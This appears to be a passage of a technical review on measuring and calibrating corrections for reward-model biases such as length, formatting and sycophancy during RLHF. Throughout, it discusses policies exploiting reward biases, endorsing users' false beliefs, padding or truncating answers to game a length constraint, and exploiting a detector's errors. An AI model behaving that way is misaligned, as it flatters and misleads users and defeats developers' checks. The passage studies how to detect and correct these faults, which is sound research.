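Reporting the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average length together helps detect overcorrection on open-ended prompts. If the raw rate falls while the length-controlled rate stays level, comparing the answers at their actual lengths can show whether readers have lost anything. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend a judge whose criteria are independent of the reward used for training, since a judge with the same criteria may share the reward's faults.

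### Finding biases that nobody listed

Automated searches can find features that developers hadn't thought to check. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose biases in plain English and refine them over several rounds. The method recovered known biases and found new ones. For example, Skywork-V2-8B often mistakenly favoured responses with redundant spacing. Refining the candidates worked better than searching without refinement.

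*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search that seems well suited to finding overcorrections. It starts with 50 preference pairs and proposes explanations for why the reward model scored one response above the other. It keeps an explanation only if the reward model disagreed with the human preference and the explanation passes a counterfactual test in both directions. If a reward model often chose a terse answer when people wanted a detailed one, the search could identify a penalty on detail. But 50 pairs may include few disagreements. If the reward model agreed with people on 80% of them, only 10 would be left, and some of those could be labelling errors.

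Any bias found this way is measured on a fixed set of responses, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring it again in the policy's answers. For instance, a reward model might favour redundant spacing without the policy learning to exploit it.

Automated searches can also reveal when a benchmark is one-sided. *UNMASK* (2026) searches the responses in RewardBench 2 for superficial cues, without testing any reward model. In the Focus subset, the strongest cues were mostly length and formatting, and they predicted the rejected response. A reward model could therefore improve its Focus score by penalising long or heavily formatted answers, even if the penalty went too far.

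## How should a correction be calibrated to a target?

To calibrate a correction, a developer first decides how much the reward should depend on a feature, based on a judgement about what readers need. The developer then looks for the correction strength that produces that dependence, mostly by measurement.

### Choosing the target

The simplest target is a reward that doesn't depend on the biased feature at all. Balanced training data, ODIN and Huang and colleagues' fitted curve at full strength are all meant to achieve some version of this. Setting this target requires no human data, and it suits features with no plausible value, such as redundant spacing. It is harder to defend for length. Hu and colleagues trace part of length's effect on preferences to the amount of information in a response, and a zero target can remove the credit for that information too. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025),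 in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, add that length is sometimes part of what makes an answer good. If a user asks for at most 150 words, a reward that doesn't depend on length can't reflect whether the answer complied.

Fein and colleagues aim for length to have no effect on reward once correctness is fixed. This target is easy to test when a program can check the answer. Read strictly, though, it gives a full correct answer no advantage over a bare one, and it has no clear meaning for a task like writing a letter of complaint, where correctness is not well defined.

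A third option is to match the preferences of careful annotators. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare reward models with the human majority, and Bu and colleagues learn a separate length preference for each prompt from the labels. This target gives credit for useful detail, but it also copies the annotators' faults. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that annotators favor agreement most when they label answers to their own prompts, because they may share the misconception in the prompt. If so, the labels should come from people who didn't write the prompts and who have time to check the facts.

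The developer has to convert human choices into reward points. If people prefer the longer of two otherwise matched answers 60% of the time, the log odds are log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If the answers differ by 200 tokens, the slope is 0.2 per 100 tokens, which is the target in the running example. The developer should average the log odds over pairs, not the win rates. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine comparisons and 1% of the time in a tenth. The average win rate is 54%, but the average log odds are −0.09. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that a reward that fits such preferences exactly would score agreement slightly lower on average.

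The user's stated wish is the most direct evidence of what one reader wants. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* and Cai and colleagues both use it as the target for length. But most users don't state a length, and this target fails for sycophancy, because a user may well want to hear that they are right.

The last candidate is the model's level before preference training, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses as a ceiling on agreement with false claims. A developer can measure it by sampling from the reference policy. The ceiling stops training from making the problem worse, but it doesn't correct a bad starting level, so a model that began by endorsing 30% of false claims may go on doing so. For length, the same ceiling could block useful growth, since the best policy in Bu and colleagues' experiment wrote longer answers than the model it started from.

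For length and formatting, the best default target seems to be what careful annotators choose on matched pairs, unless the user has stated a preference. Confidence and agreement have better standards, because scoring rules tie confidence to accuracy and Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should shift a belief. The starting level is then useful as a safety limit.

### Sweeping the correction strength

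Lamparth and colleagues recommend a sweep when a correction has failed to improve a policy's answers. The developer measures the reward's slope g on a feature f and subtracts a fraction c of the effect:

r_c(x, y) = r(x, y) − c · g · f(x, y)

They then train a policy, or select answers by best-of-N, with several values of c between 0 and 1, and plot the true quality of the answers against c. If some value beats no correction, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the correction was removing useful information.

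In the running example the measured slope is 0.5 and the target is 0.2, so

c = (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6

A developer who doesn't know the target would hope to find the same value from the quality of the answers. A simple model shows that the scale of the scores can affect whether the sweep finds it. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and length is independent of everything else that makes an answer good, which we can call other quality. The reward correctly gives 0.5 points for each standard deviation of other quality, but it also gives 0.5 points per 100 tokens, when only 0.2 is justified. With β at 1, the uncorrected policy's answers are on average 50 tokens longer than the reference policy's and half a standard deviation higher in other quality. True quality rises by 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35.

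| c | Slope left | Gain in true quality, same β | Gain in true quality, same β, scores rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.320 | 0.371 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.290 | 0.381 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.270 | 0.374 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.354 |

Without rescaling, every correction makes the answers worse. The policy loses some useful length, its other improvements stay the same, and it ends up closer to the reference policy. In the last column, the developer multiplies the corrected scores to restore their original standard deviation. Lamparth and colleagues define this variant to separate a change of scale from a change of direction. All five policies are then equally far from the reference policy, and quality peaks at 0.6.

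In the model, extra words never stop helping, which exaggerates the problem. If they do stop, even the unscaled sweep can peak between 0 and 1. The rescaled curve is also fairly flat near its peak, and any c from 0.3 to 0.8 achieves at least about two thirds of the possible improvement, so a rough estimate of the target may be good enough.

Another possible reason that no value of c helps in a sweep is that the reference policy's longer answers happen to be better, as in Lamparth and colleagues' example of overcorrection. In that case, quality falls linearly as c rises. Repeating the sweep with a different reference policy could reveal this, since length and quality may not be correlated in the same way in its answers.

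Published sweeps on real models have measured other things. Fein and colleagues varied the strength of their confidence correction but checked only the reward model. Huang and colleagues trained policies at several strengths but scored them by length-controlled win rate, which still responds to length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, one Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when it was asked for answers of different lengths. Scoring a sweep this way could lead to choosing a strength partly for the length it produces.

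Data corrections can also be tested at several strengths. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the studies of balanced data report no partial version of the correction, so nobody can tell whether it removes too much or something useful. A developer could test this by discarding a quarter, half or three quarters of the surplus pairs.

### Training on stated lengths

Some methods put the target into the training data. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* introduces length-instruction fine-tuning, or LIFT, which adds a word limit to the prompts of existing preference pairs. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 words and the rejected one 120. LIFT makes two new pairs:

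- With a limit of 210 words, both answers comply, so the 200-word answer still wins.
- With a limit drawn at random between 120 and 200 words, only the shorter answer complies, so the labels swap.

If the preferred answer was already the shorter one, it wins under both limits. Long answers therefore win or lose in the training data depending on the request, a pattern the model can't learn from corrective data that always favours short answers. The researchers turned 3,200 pairs into 5,954 pairs with length limits, skipping those whose answers differed by less than 10 words, and used DPO to train on the old and new pairs together.

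The method's test used prompts from AlpacaEval and set each length limit to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. Each response was compared with that shortest answer and lost automatically if it exceeded the limit.

| Llama 2 70B trained with | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 216 |
| R-DPO | 45.0% | 7.7% | 178 |
| LIFT and DPO | 7.1% | 13.6% | 151 |

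The length penalty in R-DPO shortened answers without teaching the model to follow a limit. LIFT taught the model to follow limits, and it still broke fewer than 10% of them when the researchers cut them to a tenth of their original size. Almost all of the higher win rate comes from compliance, since the win rates among answers within the limit work out to 13%, 14% and 15%.

A similar version with minimum lengths reduced violations by Llama 3 8B Instruct from 19.8% to 3.2%, so the method can lengthen answers as well as shorten them. LIFT's effect is less clear when the user states no length. The paper reports no loss of performance on such prompts, but the results are mixed. The Llama 3 model's answers shrank from 308 to 285 words, and its raw win rate fell from 25.8% to 22.7% while its length-controlled rate stayed level. This can indicate a mild overcorrection, although a drop of this size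 could easily be chance.

Cai and colleagues found that training data with length limits can make a reward model attend to length at the expense of content. They trained reward models on an extended version of LIFT and tested them on pairs that GPT-4o had rewritten so that the better answer was sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. The models learned the limits quickly, but their accuracy on these pairs fell below that of models trained without limits.

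Ordinary reward models had a related fault, because their scores hardly depended on the prompt. When the researchers replaced each prompt with the words "empty prompt", one model's accuracy dropped only from 63.0% to 62.2%. Across six models, at least 85% of verdicts stayed the same with an empty or unrelated prompt. A model with this fault can't reward detail only where the user wants it.

Their remedy, response-conditioned modelling, keeps the response fixed and compares two prompts. Take a preferred answer w of 200 words and a rejected answer l of 120. Let x₁ be the prompt with a limit that w breaks, such as 150 words, and x₂ the prompt with a limit that l meets. The extra loss is

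−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x₁, w)) − λ log σ(r(x₂, l) − r(x, l))

where λ balances the two parts. The first part teaches the reward model that the 200-word answer suits the original request better than the request for 150 words. The second teaches it that the 120-word answer suits the limited request better than the original. Each comparison contains the same text twice, so a general preference for long or short answers can't explain the label.

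In this design, preferred answers always break the added limit and rejected answers always meet it. A reward model could therefore fit both parts without counting words, by giving every answer a middling score whenever the prompt contains a limit. Adding preferred answers that comply and rejected answers that don't would remove this shortcut. Cai and colleagues report that their reward models followed length instructions better, so the models can't have learned only the shortcut. They also report that these models beat ODIN and other baselines on quality, and that the matching version of DPO produced the best answers while writing less than the alternatives.

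For prompts that don't state a length, the reward still comes from the original labels, so the developer has to choose a target separately. Stating a length doesn't guarantee that the model will meet it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *LIFEBENCH* that models asked for very long texts often stop far too early or refuse.

### Holding a feature at a set level

Constrained reinforcement learning adjusts the penalty during training instead of fixing it in advance. Suppose the target is an average of 200 tokens. After each batch, the developer updates the penalty per token, λ, by the rule

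new λ = old λ + η · (average length − 200)

where η is a small step size. At an average of 240 tokens the penalty rises, and at 190 it falls. If 200 is only a ceiling, λ stops at zero. If the average must equal 200, λ can turn negative and reward extra words. Either way, the penalty weakens once answers become too short, which a fixed penalty doesn't do. *LEASH* used a scheme of this kind to shorten reasoning.

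The constraint controls only average length. A policy could average 200 tokens by padding simple answers and cutting difficult ones short, so the developer needs separate targets for different kinds of prompt, or at least separate checks.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* applies a constraint to agreement and derives the smallest correction that satisfies it. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and let A be 1 if the response endorses that belief and 0 if it doesn't. The trained policy may endorse the belief no more often than the reference policy does. Among all policies that obey this rule, the paper looks for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. Its theorem proves that there is exactly one, and that training on the reward r − λA produces it, with

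λ = max(0, β log(m₁ / m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over the others. If agreeing responses have no advantage, λ is zero. Otherwise the penalty brings agreement back to exactly the starting level. It subtracts the same amount from every agreeing response's reward, so it doesn't change which of them the policy is more likely to produce.

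For example, suppose the reference policy endorses a false belief 30% of the time, β is 0.1, every agreeing response scores 1.2 and every other response scores 1.0. Ordinary training would raise endorsement to 76%. The formula gives a penalty of 0.2, which returns endorsement to 30%. A penalty of 0.4 would lower it to about 5%. That would be better on this prompt, but the same penalty would suppress correct agreement when the user is right.

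Average scores aren't enough to set the penalty. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses score 0.9 and the other 10% score 1.5. Their average, 0.96, is below the 1.0 scored by responses that don't agree, yet the formula gives a penalty of 0.27. Without that penalty, training with β at 0.1 would favour the few high-scoring responses so strongly that endorsement would rise to 87%.

The experiments support the diagnosis but don't test the correction. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. Many prompts may therefore need no penalty, but average scores aren't enough to identify them.

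Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which keeps average agreement at its starting level. Both versions need a detector to identify which beliefs are false and which responses endorse them. If the detector mistakes a true belief for a false one, the correction penalises justified agreement. The paper also warns that a policy can learn to exploit the detector's errors.

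### A procedure for one correction

The steps below combine these methods to calibrate a length correction. Some of the steps have experimental support, but none of the studies described here tested the whole sequence.

1. Set the target and its uncertainty before training. Ask people to choose between matched answers that differ by about 200 tokens. If 60% of 400 choices favour the longer answer, the 95% interval is about 55 to 65%, which gives a slope of 0.1 to 0.3 per 100 tokens. With a measured slope of 0.5, c should be between about 0.4 and 0.8. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the comparison with human choices, but the conversion into a correction strength is only a recommendation.

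2. Measure the reward's slope within prompts, on answers from the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues' best-of-N test on real reward models supports this step. They also recommend repeating the measurement on a second audit set with labels from a different source, which they tested only in simulation.

3. Divide the prompts into three sets, one for fitting the correction, one for choosing its strength and one for the final check. Each should include requests that need detail and requests that don't. Separate test prompts are standard practice. The third set is needed because the best of several strengths will look better than it is on the prompts used to choose it.

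4. Try c at 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with the scores rescaled to their original spread. Best-of-N selection is a cheap first pass, and the developer can then train policies at zero and at the two most promising strengths. Lamparth and colleagues recommend both the sweep and the rescaling, but the combination is untested on real models.

5. Judge the answers by correctness where possible, and otherwise by people or by a judge whose criteria are independent of the reward. Record raw win rates, length, confidence and sycophancy. The GRPO experiment with a length penalty showed why side effects matter.

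6. Repeat the comparison with a reference policy from another model family, and use several training runs for each. Lamparth and colleagues' proof supports testing more than one reference policy, but the value of checking exactly two is a recommendation. Their GRPO results suggest that even four runs may be too few.

7. Accept a strength only if three conditions hold for both reference policies. The interval for the remaining slope, measured on the trained policy's own answers, must overlap the target range. The interval for the change in quality must exclude any loss larger than a margin set in advance, and each side effect must stay within its own margin. If several strengths pass, take the weakest and confirm it once on the final set of prompts. If none passes, stop adjusting the coefficient and use a correction that varies with the prompt. This stopping rule is a recommendation, and the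 margins depend on how much harm a worse answer would do.
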